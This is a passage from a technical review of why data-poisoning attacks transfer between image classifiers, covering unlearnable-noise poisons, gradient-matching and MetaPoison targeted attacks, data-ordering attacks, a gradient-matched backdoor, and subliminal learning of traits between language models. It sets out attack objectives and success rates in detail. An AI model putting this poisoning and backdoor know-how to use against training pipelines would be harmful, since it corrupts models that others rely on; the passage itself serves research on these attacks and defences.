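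Other results make it unlikely that the learning rate explains everything. The three pretrained columns of the table apparently share a rate, yet accuracy under error-minimizing noise ranges from 28.33% to 61.82%. GUE and BAIT also did severe damage to the ImageNet network, so a rate of 0.001 doesn't stop a victim from learning noise. A cleaner experiment would train each kind of victim at both a low and a high rate. The evidence that starting weights matter is good, but the size of their effect will remain uncertain until someone runs that experiment.

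### A poison that survives pretraining

BAIT held the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40%. Its search uses one noise pattern $\delta^i$ for each class $i$ and has two levels, like the original poisoning problem:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\,\hat{\ell}(y^j, x^i + \delta^j, \hat{w}^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w}^* \in \arg\min_{\hat{w}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\hat{\ell}(y^i, x^i + \delta^i, \hat{w}), \qquad i \ne j.$$

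The inner problem trains the surrogate on correctly labeled images, each with its class's noise added. The outer problem adjusts the noise so that adding the cat noise to a picture of a dog makes the surrogate classify it as a cat. Only the search uses these wrong labels. In the finished dataset, pictures of dogs have the dog noise and the label "dog".

In terms of the small example, the search forces $b$ to exceed $a$ in a network where $a$ is already large. Error-minimizing noise doesn't require this. Once a surrogate can classify the images from their natural content, its loss is low regardless of the noise, and strengthening the noise would lower it little further.

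This would explain why giving the older methods a pretrained surrogate barely helped two of them. Accuracy moved from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimizing noise and from 82.72% to 82.65% for TUE, though it fell from 74.46% to 56.08% for the robust noise. A mismatch in starting weights between surrogate and victim therefore can't be the main reason the first two failed. BAIT hardly needed a pretrained surrogate, so the attacker's objective mattered more than the surrogate's starting weights. On CIFAR-100, pretrained victims reached 22.83% accuracy when BAIT's surrogate had started from random weights and 20.77% when it had been pretrained.

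The choice of wrong class matters too. When the search used only the class that the surrogate most easily confused with the true one, the victim reached 23.68%. Adding random classes and then the least similar ones lowered this to 14.40%. This fits the idea that the noise has to overpower the image, since getting the network to classify a dog as a truck takes a stronger pattern than getting it to classify the dog as a cat.

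Pretraining therefore defeats some poisons but not others, and which ones it defeats depends partly on the architecture. GUE reduced the pretrained ResNet-18 to 23.17% accuracy but left a pretrained ResNet-50 at 71.42%, even though the attacker had computed each poison on the victim's own architecture. BAIT held the ResNet-50 to 14.82%. Like the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues, however, BAIT weakens when some of the training images are clean. With a tenth of them clean, the pretrained ResNet-18 recovered to 71.88%, slightly more than the 67.57% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone.

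*When Priors Backfire* did not test those adversarial poisons, although they would distinguish between the explanations better than any poison in the table. A network pretrained on natural photographs has presumably learned many natural fragile features. If so, a poison built from such features might still work on a pretrained network, where artificial noise fails. But the network has also learned the visible content, and might rely on that instead.

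### Freezing the early layers

Fine-tuning often freezes some of the pretrained layers, so training can't change them. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* used the same training recipe for all its victims, which removes the learning-rate problem, but every pretrained victim had at least some frozen layers. The study therefore can't show what effect pretrained weights have when training can change every layer.

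Its ResNet-18 has four blocks of layers, numbered from the input. The table shows percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for a randomly initialized victim and for pretrained victims with different blocks frozen.

| Victim | Clean training | Error-minimizing | Robust error-minimizing | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, nothing frozen | 93.40 | 18.47 | 17.25 | 13.91 |
| Pretrained, blocks 3 and 4 frozen | 93.42 | 43.15 | 24.83 | 12.41 |
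| Pretrained, block 1 frozen | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.38 | 33.61 |
| Pretrained, blocks 1 and 2 frozen | 90.54 | 64.93 | 45.76 | 79.27 |

The autoregressive column is the most informative. When the first two blocks started with pretrained weights but could still change, autoregressive noise did as much damage as it did to a network that started from random weights. When those blocks were frozen, it did little harm. Starting with good early layers didn't protect the victim from this poison, apparently because training could change those layers to detect the noise. Error-minimizing noise, by contrast, lost much of its strength even when the early blocks were trainable.

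*When Priors Backfire* also froze one stage of its network at a time and found the same general pattern. Freezing either of the two early stages raised accuracy for several poisons, while freezing a late stage lowered it. GUE lost much of its effect when the first stage was frozen. This helps explain why GUE worked better in that study (23.17% accuracy) than in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (55.29%), where the pretrained victims in the main comparison had frozen early layers.

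*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* explains the protection as filtering. Pretrained early layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, whereas the noise has relatively more of its energy in fine detail. Let $\Phi$ be the output of the early layers. For small noise $\delta$,

$$\Phi(x + \delta) \approx \Phi(x) + \nabla_x \Phi(x)\,\delta.$$

If the last term is close to zero, the later layers receive almost the same input from a poisoned image as from a clean one. Because the label is correct, the poisoned image then moves those layers' parameters in almost the same direction as a clean image would, so it acts as ordinary training data.

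The direct measurements are weaker evidence for filtering than they appear. With frozen early layers, the cosine similarity between the features of clean and poisoned images stayed above 0.98 in the first two blocks. But the noise is so small that the pixels of a typical CIFAR-10 image and its poisoned copy already have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or higher, and networks trained from scratch still learn the noise. The study also found that networks trained from scratch on poisoned images amplify the noise from layer to layer, but this may be a result of their having learned to rely on it.

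The study's pretraining experiment supports the account better. It pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which forced those layers to extract information about the class. Victims that started from this network reached 72.04% accuracy when trained on error-minimizing noise, compared with 57.71% after ordinary pretraining. On autoregressive noise, they reached 66.91%, compared with 53.65%. Giving the extra classifiers more weight weakened the poisons further. The study's own poison, which keeps the texture statistics of early features close to natural ones, limited an ImageNet-pretrained victim with frozen early layers to 32.96% accuracy. The seven older methods left it between 46.88% and 66.77%.

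The attacker can also compute the noise on the victim's exact pretrained weights. In one test, this reduced the victim's accuracy to about 28%, but victims that started from other ImageNet weights or from CIFAR-100 weights kept an accuracy of 45% or more. The architecture and the poisoned images were the same throughout, so the transfer failed because the starting weights changed.

However, a surrogate could work better if it also trained a block that the victim kept frozen. Against a victim that trained only its last two blocks and its final layer, a surrogate with the same two trainable blocks gave 48.05%, while one that also trained the second block gave 28.19% (lower is better for the attacker).

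### Changing what the network learns to do

All the victims so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks with other objectives also learn the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. They compared ordinary supervised learning with three self-supervised objectives, which need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. Diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

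They built two datasets by changing images until a trained network's internal features matched those of an image from the labelled class. For the non-robust dataset, they used an ordinary network and allowed only small changes to a randomly chosen starting image, so only fragile patterns matched the label. For the robust dataset, they used an adversarially trained network and did not limit the changes, so the visible content matched too.

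They then trained a network $f_T^{(g)}$ with each objective $T$ on images containing only the features $g$, and fitted a linear classifier $p$ to its outputs. The usefulness of $g$ under that objective is the best accuracy that such a classifier achieves:

$$U(g, \mathcal{D}, T) = \max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \, \mathbf{1}\big[\,p(f_T^{(g)}(x)) = y\,\big].$$

Dividing this by the accuracy from natural images under the same objective gives the relative usefulness, so a value of 1 would mean the features are as useful as complete images. Li and colleagues obtained the following results (Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes):

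| Objective | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Under supervised learning on CIFAR-10, the non-robust features are at least as useful as the robust ones. Under the other objectives, the non-robust features lose at least half of their usefulness, while the robust features keep most of theirs. The non-robust features are still somewhat useful. A contrastive model reaches 78.51% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (Li et al.), and 0.433 of that would be about 34%, well above guessing.

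Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning, and not "real" features. The table does not fully support this conclusion. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so a supervised network has to learn the fragile pattern to predict the label. A self-supervised network is trained without labels during this stage, so nothing in its training favors a faint pattern over the visible object. It may fail to learn the pattern even if the pattern is just as predictive.

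A second experiment partly answers this objection by reversing the direction. Li and colleagues extracted fragile features from a contrastive model by slightly changing images of pure random noise, so the images contained no visible objects to learn from instead of the pattern. Contrastive learning on these images gave 60.02% accuracy, while supervised learning gave 18.71%. The supervised network had labels and could predict them only from the pattern, but it still learned little that worked on natural images. The features therefore lose usefulness in both directions, so the absence of labels can't be the whole cause.

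The models differed in architecture and training as well as objective. The contrastive comparison is the fairest, because the masked-image model was a transformer and the diffusion model used yet another architecture. But even in that comparison, the supervised network trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, and the contrastive network trained for 2,000 epochs at 0.0001. The contrastive network was a ResNet-18, while the paper calls the supervised network a ResNet-50 in one place and a ResNet-18 in another.

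The transfer of evasion attacks also depends on the objective. In Li and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised networks of different design but poorly between objectives, even when the architecture was the same. However, the effect across objectives varied with the attack. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Without the random image changes and extra output layers that contrastive learning uses, the same attack reduced it to 59.76%, and an attack that pushed an image's features away from their original position reduced it to 33.20%. An attack on the ordinary classification loss reduced it to 0.78%.

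### Sharing a feature depends on how both models learn

The shared-feature explanation needs to account for both the data and the objective $T$, as Li and colleagues' definition of usefulness already does. For poisoning, $T$ must also include the starting weights and the layers that training can change. Two learners then share a feature if both would come to rely on it when each trains on the same data by its own procedure. Under this definition, two networks with the same architecture can fail to share a feature, as the pretrained and randomly initialized ResNet-18s did with error-minimizing noise.

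The amended explanation is more accurate but predicts less, because neither Ilyas and colleagues' definition nor the measurements above give a general rule for which of the available patterns a model will learn under a given training procedure.

The alignment explanation needs a similar change. Its step-by-step form already follows the parameters from their starting values, so it can in principle cover pretrained victims if the attacker measures the poisoning gradient along a training run with the victim's starting weights. None of these studies measured poisoning gradients. They also didn't compare the input gradients of pretrained and randomly initialized networks after clean training, so the two kinds of victim might also have differed as finished models.

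## Experiments on the course of training

A poison that ruins a randomly initialized network can leave a pretrained one almost unharmed, so its effect depends on where training starts. Experiments with targeted poisons show how much the rest of training matters. Attackers who use these poisons usually alter at most 1% of the training images, keep the labels correct, and try to make the victim give one particular test image, the target, a chosen wrong label. Because most images of every class stay clean, the attackers have to account for how the victim trains, which Fowl and colleagues could ignore. The poisons have to move the parameters gradually against the pull of the clean data.

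### Looking ahead a few steps

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) approximates the two-level poisoning problem by following training for two steps at a time. The attacker trains a partly trained surrogate for two steps on clean and poisoned images, then measures how far it is from giving the target the chosen label. Differentiating back through both steps shows how to change the poisons. Because the victim's starting weights are unknown and a poison can appear in a batch at any time, the attacker averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. The surrogates keep training between changes to the poisons, and each restarts from new random weights when it reaches the end of its run. (A different Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimizing noise.)

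Poisons made with a single surrogate overfitted that network's weights at that epoch and failed to steer new networks. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at about 24. It was 60% when the surrogates were given new random weights and 51% when they kept their original starting weights, though a gap of that size is uncertain if each figure rests on about 100 victims. Looking one training step ahead was too few, but anything from two to nine steps gave roughly the same success, and twelve gave slightly more. Using surrogates from many points in many training runs therefore helped more than looking further ahead in one run.

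The poisons' effect builds up over training. Huang and colleagues used a loss that falls below zero when the target takes the chosen label. During the attacker's search, the average loss across the surrogates after two steps of training on the poisons fell from about 9 to about 4 and then stopped falling, so two steps did not usually change the label. A full training run did change it. In one test, 72 ResNet-20 victims were trained on data with 5% poison, and the loss on the target drifted down to about −6. In 72 unpoisoned networks, it rose from the same starting level to about 12. The two groups' accuracy on ordinary images was indistinguishable throughout training.

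With less poison, chance in training decided whether the attack succeeded. For one target image and 500 poisons, 300 victim models shared an architecture and training settings and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The attack succeeded against about half of them. A theory that compares architectures and data distributions predicts the same result for all 300.

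### Two gradients in one model

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method. If the attacker could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the victim that label. The attacker can't do that, but can perturb correctly labelled images until they push the parameters in a similar direction. Let $x_t$ be the target, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label and $\delta_i$ the perturbation of poison $i$. The two gradients are

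$$g_{\text{target}} = \nabla_w \ell(y_{\text{adv}}, x_t, w), \qquad g_{\text{poison}} = \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(y_i, x_i + \delta_i, w),$$

and the attacker chooses the perturbations to maximize the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\gamma = \frac{g_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{poison}}}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|_2 \, \|g_{\text{poison}}\|_2}.$$

This alignment differs from the one that explains the transfer of evasion attacks. Both gradients here are the surrogate's, with one entry per parameter, whereas Demontis and colleagues' $R$ compares the input gradients of two models, with one entry per pixel. $\cos\gamma$ can't be computed between a ResNet and a VGG network because they have different parameters. Geiping and colleagues cite the evasion result as a parallel for their method, but a high $\cos\gamma$ in the surrogate doesn't imply that the surrogate and the victim have similar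 input gradients.

The connection to poisoning gradients is closer. One training step of size $\eta$ on the poisons changes the attacker's loss on the target by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{target}}^{\top} g_{\text{poison}}$. Moving the poisons to increase this product therefore follows the poisoning gradient for a single training step. Gradient matching keeps one step of the full step-by-step derivative and ignores the gradients' lengths, while *MetaPoison* keeps two steps.

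Even a small cosine can be enough if it persists over many steps. Suppose the target's gradient and the gradient of the whole training batch both have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.02 and the step size is 0.01. Each step lowers the attacker's loss by only 0.0002, but 10,000 such steps lower it by 2, which multiplies the probability of the wrong label by about seven.

Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the gradient of the attacker's loss changes at a rate of at most $B$ as the parameters move, and let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the whole training loss, clean data included. With $\gamma$ now the angle between $g_{\text{target}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$, a step lowers the attacker's loss if

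$$\eta B < \beta \cos\gamma \, \frac{\|g_{\text{target}}\|_2}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|_2}$$

for some fixed $\beta < 1$. (The paper's statement of the result has the ratio upside down, but its proof gives this form.) If the condition keeps holding and the cosine stays above some positive value, training approaches a point where the attacker's loss is flat. That point need not have a low loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds.

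The assumption that the cosine stays positive at all the weights the victim passes through is demanding, because the attacker has arranged this at only one set of weights, those of a finished surrogate. For a poisoned ResNet-18, however, the average cosine between the target's gradient and each batch's gradient stayed above zero throughout training. For a clean ResNet-18, it was positive only early in training and then turned negative, so ordinary training was moving the network away from the wrong label.

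An attacker needs only a fully trained model to make the poison, even though the poison acts throughout training. With 1% of the training data poisoned and colour changes limited to 16/255, gradient matching from one trained ResNet-18 succeeded 90.0% of the time on newly trained ResNet-18s. In the same comparison, *MetaPoison*, which used 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, succeeded 42.5% of the time.

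Some objectives computed on a finished model work less well than this. Geiping and colleagues also tried two older objectives that move the poisons close to the target in the surrogate's last layer of features. These succeeded 1.25% and 3.75% of the time on ResNet-18. A victim that trains from scratch learns its own features, and poisons that are close to the target in the surrogate's features apparently don't stay close in the victim's. On a six-layer network with twice the colour budget, the same two objectives succeeded 52.5% and 78.75% of the time, which fits Suciu and colleagues' success with a similar method on a small digit classifier.

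Shared features still have a role in gradient matching. In the last layer, the gradient that an example produces is the product of its features and its prediction errors, so the inner product for the target and one poison is

$$\big[\varphi(x_t)^{\top}\varphi(x_i + \delta_i)\big]\,\big[(p_t - y_{\text{adv}})^{\top}(p_i - y_i)\big].$$

The victim's last layer moves the right way only if the victim, too, computes related features for the two images and makes related errors on them. The earlier layers also contribute, and may account for most of the effect. Huang and colleagues found that their successful poisons were not close to the target in the last layer's features.

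### Transfer to other architectures

Huang and colleagues first varied how the victim trains. They made 500 poisoned dog images for each of ten target bird images, using a six-layer convolutional network with one learning rate, one batch size and no regularization, and trained 30 victims per target in each new setting. Large changes in the learning rate or batch size lowered the attack's success rate a little, and random crops and flips didn't lower it much either.

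Geiping and colleagues' poisons were less robust to crops and flips. Their success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim trained with these augmentations, and recovered to 91.25% when the attacker also applied them while computing the poisons. So a mismatch in training procedure, rather than in architecture, can account for part of an apparent failure to transfer.

Huang and colleagues then tested how poisons transferred between the six-layer network, VGG13 and ResNet-20. Poisons made on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two. But poisons made on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet-20 than the reverse. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the alignment of the two networks' poisoning gradients can't explain this difference by itself.

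The full linear formula could still explain this result, because it also contains the length of the victim's gradient. VGG13 may be easier to poison, in which case poisons from the six-layer network should also work better on it than on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that poisons crafted on VGG13 are poor. VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of each batch and may act as a regularizer while the attacker searches for poisons. That would resemble the complexity explanation, in which the surrogate's loss surface determines how general the poison is. VGG13 and ResNet-20 also differ in depth and in their connections between layers, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

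*Witches' Brew* tests more cleanly what goes wrong when poisons made on one architecture are used on another. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a colour budget of 8/255.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | 49 | 38 | 35 |

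Averaging over four ResNet-18s removes much of what is peculiar to any one of them. If peculiarities of the surrogate's weights were the main obstacle, as the complexity explanation claims, poisons from four surrogates should have transferred better. They did somewhat better on ResNet-18 and no better on VGG11. Adding two VGG11s as surrogates raised success on VGG11 to 35%, so VGG11 isn't inherently hard to poison. The poisons from ResNet-18 depended on something that ResNet-18s share with one another, and largely with MobileNetV2, but not with VGG11. This favours the version of the alignment explanation that compares poisoning gradients, although Geiping and colleagues did not measure the cosine in the victims on which the poisons worked poorly.

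### Retraining and nearby models

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from the fact that many different settings of the parameters fit the same poisoned data. A poison that works at one of them may fail at the next, so they prepare for the worst model in the neighbourhood. Let $Q$ be the attacker's loss on the target and $w^*$ the surrogate's trained parameters:

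$$\min_{\text{poison}} \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \; Q(w^* + v).$$

The inner step moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that most weakens the attack, and the outer step improves the poison at those parameters. The relevant smoothness is in how the attacker's loss changes with the *parameters*, whereas evasion attacks benefit from smoothness with respect to the input.

Adding this step to gradient matching raised success on CIFAR-10 from 35.4% to 48.4% at a colour budget of 8/255, and from 72.9% to 80.1% at 16/255. It also helped on every architecture that He and colleagues tried. The last column of the table, computed from their figures, gives success on each victim as a share of success on ResNet-18, the surrogate's architecture.

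| Victim | Gradient matching | With the nearby-model step | Share of ResNet-18's success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% | 94% / 94% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 59% / 59% |
| Vision transformer (pretrained) | 36.2% | 41.5% | 50% / 52% |

The shares barely change. Optimizing a poison for nearby parameters makes it stronger everywhere, but no less specific to the surrogate's architecture. This is expected because all the nearby models have that architecture, and it agrees with the result for four ResNet-18s. Variation between runs and differences between architectures seem to be separate obstacles, and smoothing the attacker's objective addresses the first.

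The length of training may matter too. He et al. trained their victims for 160 epochs and got a lower success rate for gradient matching than the original study, which trained for 40. They attribute the difference to the number of epochs. Both kinds of victim classify clean CIFAR-10 well, with about 92% and 95% accuracy, and the three evasion explanations don't explain why the longer run should resist the poison better. The step-by-step derivative allows for this, because later training can shrink the poison's earlier effect. The two studies also used different code, so comparing training lengths within one study would give better evidence.

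The attack success rate also varied with the training method. It was 73.1% with plain stochastic gradient descent, 80.2% with Adam and 58.4% with Mix-Up, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Each figure comes from 50 repetitions, too few to conclude much from the gap between the two optimizers. Mix-Up weakened all three kinds of attack that He and colleagues tested, so its effect is probably real.

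### Changing only the order of the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, left every image and label as it was and changed only when the victim saw them. Suppose two batches have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$ at the current parameters $w$. After training on the first and then the second, the parameters are approximately

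$$w - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1.$$

Reversing the order of the batches changes the last term to $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. The first-order part is the same in either order, so order affects the victim's parameters only through this smaller correction, which arises because the update on the first batch changes the gradient of the second.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter $w$ that starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and two training examples have the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and $2(w+1)^2$. Training on the first example and then the second takes $w$ to 0.1 and then to −0.34. The reverse order takes it to −0.4 and then to −0.26. The final value depends on the order, and an attacker can try to make such differences add up over thousands of steps.

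The attacker in these experiments had no access to the victim, so it trained a small surrogate alongside it on the same batches and sorted the data by the surrogate's loss. On CIFAR-10 the surrogate was the much weaker LeNet-5, and the victim was a ResNet-18 that normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Sorting whole batches lowered this to between 78.2% and 79.7%. Sorting individual images, so that each batch held images of similar difficulty, did much more damage. The victims reached their best accuracy, between 26.1% and 31.0%, in the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data, and after that their accuracy was close to chance.

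When the attacker sorted whole batches but drew fresh ones in every epoch, the victim lost only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The larger loss from sorting whole batches seems to come from runs that reused the batches collected in the first epoch, so repetition may have caused more of it than order did. Sorting individual images still had a severe effect with fresh batches (35.2% in one variant). In another test the attacker intervened only in the tenth epoch, and one kind of reordering still left the victim 3 points worse at epoch 100, after 90 epochs of normal training.

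The quantities used in the evasion explanations play no role in these attacks. The attacker adds no pattern, natural or artificial, and perturbs no image, so the surrogate's input gradient is irrelevant. The surrogate only has to agree with the victim about which images are currently hard. Two networks might agree on this because they learn similar features, but that is a much looser similarity than relying on the same fragile patterns. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the attacks work well as long as the surrogate learns and doesn't settle at a minimum straight away, so its final state isn't what matters. These results depend on the training trajectory more plainly than any others on poisoning, because the attacker changes nothing else.

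Another attack implants a backdoor, a pattern that makes the victim give a chosen label to any image carrying it. The attacker matches gradients by selecting images instead of perturbing them, choosing genuine training images whose combined parameter gradient resembles the one that images with the pattern would produce. With a VGG16 victim, a flag-like pattern and a batch size of 32, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time with full access to the victim and 56.3% with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The rates were 77.1% and 48.8% at a batch size of 64, and 69.5% and 68.1% at 128. Results varied by 13 to 23 points between chosen labels, so the smaller gap at 128 may be due to chance. A pattern of nine white lines, which changed the images by the same amount, reached only 33.9% with full access and 17.6% with the surrogate at a batch size of 32. About 10% of images would get the chosen label without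 the attack.

The pattern alters the test image, as an evasion attack would, but no training image contains it. The surrogate helps only if images that change a ResNet-18's parameters the way the pattern does also change a VGG16's parameters that way. The results suggest that this is partly true, at least for the flag-like pattern.

### Which targets are easy to poison

Success also depends heavily on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes with each of the nine possible wrong labels, and trained eight victim models per attack. Average success was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on all eight victims, while 17.44% succeeded on fewer than 40% of their victims. Averages over ten targets, as in *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*, can therefore vary considerably with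 the choice of targets.

Xu and colleagues' main predictor is how often clean networks classify the target correctly, averaged over 40 epochs of training and 100 sets of starting weights. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest averages and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Some of that gap is trivial, because in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label in the whole experiment, the clean network already gave the label the attacker wanted. They removed those pairs when they tested their other predictors, but don't describe doing so for this comparison.

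They also compared the score with the network's confidence at the end of training. One group of aeroplanes had an average score of 0.9955 and a final confidence of 0.9985, and attacks on it succeeded 46.8% of the time. A second group had a lower score, 0.9249, and a slightly higher final confidence, 0.9999, yet attacks on it succeeded 90.5% of the time. So the score, which covers the whole training run, separated easy targets from hard ones where the final confidence did not.

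This suggests that the trajectory carries information that the finished model lacks. But Xu and colleagues chose the second group to have confidence above 0.98, which left confidence almost no room to vary. The score also averages over both 100 networks and 40 epochs, so its advantage might come from averaging over networks. Averaging only the final epoch over the same 100 networks would test this.

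The score is a weak predictor of gradient matching's success away from the extremes. Over 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the correlation was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It was stronger for one of the older feature-based attacks, at −0.511. The pattern partly reversed on TinyImageNet. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against the highest-scoring images and 25.0% against the lowest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class.

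Two other predictors need only the finished clean model. The first is the size of the single parameter update, along the gradient for the wrong label, that would make the model assign that label to the target. The second uses Lu and colleagues' bound to estimate how much poison would be needed to reach the updated parameters. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest wrong label to induce with the easiest. Each predictor ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten classes, though the differences were small compared with the variation between images. The finished model therefore gives some indication of which wrong labels are easier to induce for a target, unlike the score from the training run, which doesn't depend on the wrong label.

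### Gradients through whole training runs

*MetaPoison* and gradient matching both avoid differentiating through a complete training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made such differentiation practical for large models. Its algorithm saves a few checkpoints and reruns stretches of training from them to recover the steps in between, so the number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The derivative is exact for one run, with the order of the data and all other random choices fixed.

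Engstrom and colleagues used it to build an availability poison that lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. They report that the best earlier attack, by Lu and colleagues, lowered it only to 91%. But Lu and colleagues reported a loss of 13.73 points for a ResNet-18, so the two studies presumably placed different limits on the poison. Following the whole training run makes a much stronger poison, at least in Engstrom and colleagues' own comparison.

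For standard training routines, however, exact derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the routine to make its outcome change more smoothly with the data. The function $z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$ shows the problem in one dimension. It rises with an overall slope of 1, but the small ripple from the sine term makes its exact derivative 11 at $z = 0$ and −9 at about $z = 0.003$, so the derivative at a single point is a poor guide to the overall slope.

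This is a problem for the alignment explanation as well as for attackers. If the outcome of ordinary training fluctuates in this way, the poisoning gradients of two deep networks could have a cosine near zero even though both networks respond similarly to any change large enough to matter. A useful measure of alignment would have to average over many runs or over changes of realistic size. *MetaPoison* averages over runs by using 24 surrogates, which may be why looking only two steps ahead was enough.

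## Evidence from language models

Data made with one model can change another even when nobody designed the data to do so. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an example called subliminal learning. A language model with some trait, such as a love of owls, acts as the teacher and writes text unrelated to the trait, often lists of numbers. The researchers remove any reference to the trait and train a second model, the student, on the remaining text. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

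*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B among the models that have shown subliminal learning. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models and gave a theoretical account based on a shared starting point.

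The teacher is like the surrogate model in a transfer attack, and the student is like the victim, although the teacher isn't attacking anything. Training on data the teacher generated changes the student's weights, and the data contains no visible pattern that could explain the result.

### One small step from a shared start

The core of the shared-start argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let $f(w)$ be the list of a model's outputs on the training prompts, and let teacher and student both start from the parameters $w_0$. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change $d$, so its parameters are $w_0 + d$. If $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $w_0$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

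$$f(w_0 + d) - f(w_0) \approx Jd.$$

The student now takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's. Its parameters move by

$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J d,$$

and the inner product of this move with the teacher's change is

$$d^{\top} \Delta = \eta \, d^{\top} J^{\top} J d = \eta \|Jd\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's change does not affect the outputs ($Jd = 0$). If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some trait loss $Q$, then $d$ points along the negative gradient of $Q$, and the student's step also lowers $Q$.

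Suppose the model has two parameters and one output on the unrelated data, with $J = (1, 2)$, and the teacher's change is $d = (0.1, 0)$. The output rises by 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves by $(0.01, 0.02)$, whose inner product with $d$ is positive, at 0.001. The student has picked up some of the teacher's change in the first parameter, but it has moved twice as far in the second, which the teacher did not change. The guarantee therefore covers the general direction of the student's move, but does not mean that the student ends up with the teacher's parameters.

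Different starts remove the guarantee. Write $J_T$ and $J_S$ for the Jacobians of teacher and student at their own starting points, and $g_T$ and $g_S$ for the gradients of the trait loss there. Part of the student's step now comes from ordinary differences between the two models. A control student trained on the outputs of an unchanged teacher takes that part too, so subtracting the control leaves $\eta J_S^{\top} J_T d$. If the teacher's change was $d = -\alpha g_T$ for some small $\alpha$, the student's trait loss changes, relative to the control, by

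$$-\eta\alpha \, (J_S g_S)^{\top} (J_T g_T).$$

This is $-\eta\alpha\|Jg\|^2$ if the two models start from the same parameters, so it cannot be positive, but it can have either sign if they start from different ones. If the student in the example has $J_S = (-1, 2)$ and the first parameter controls the trait in both models, the student moves by $(-0.01, 0.02)$ relative to the control and loses as much of the trait as the first student gained.

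Multiplied by $\eta$, the vector $J_S g_S$ is the derivative of the student's trait loss after one training step with respect to the target outputs in its training data. It is therefore a one-step poisoning gradient, taken with respect to the labels instead of the inputs. The teacher's outputs shift along the corresponding gradient for its own base model, so transfer between different models depends on the cosine between the two poisoning gradients. That cosine is 1 when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Transfer in evasion depends in the same way on the cosine between input gradients.

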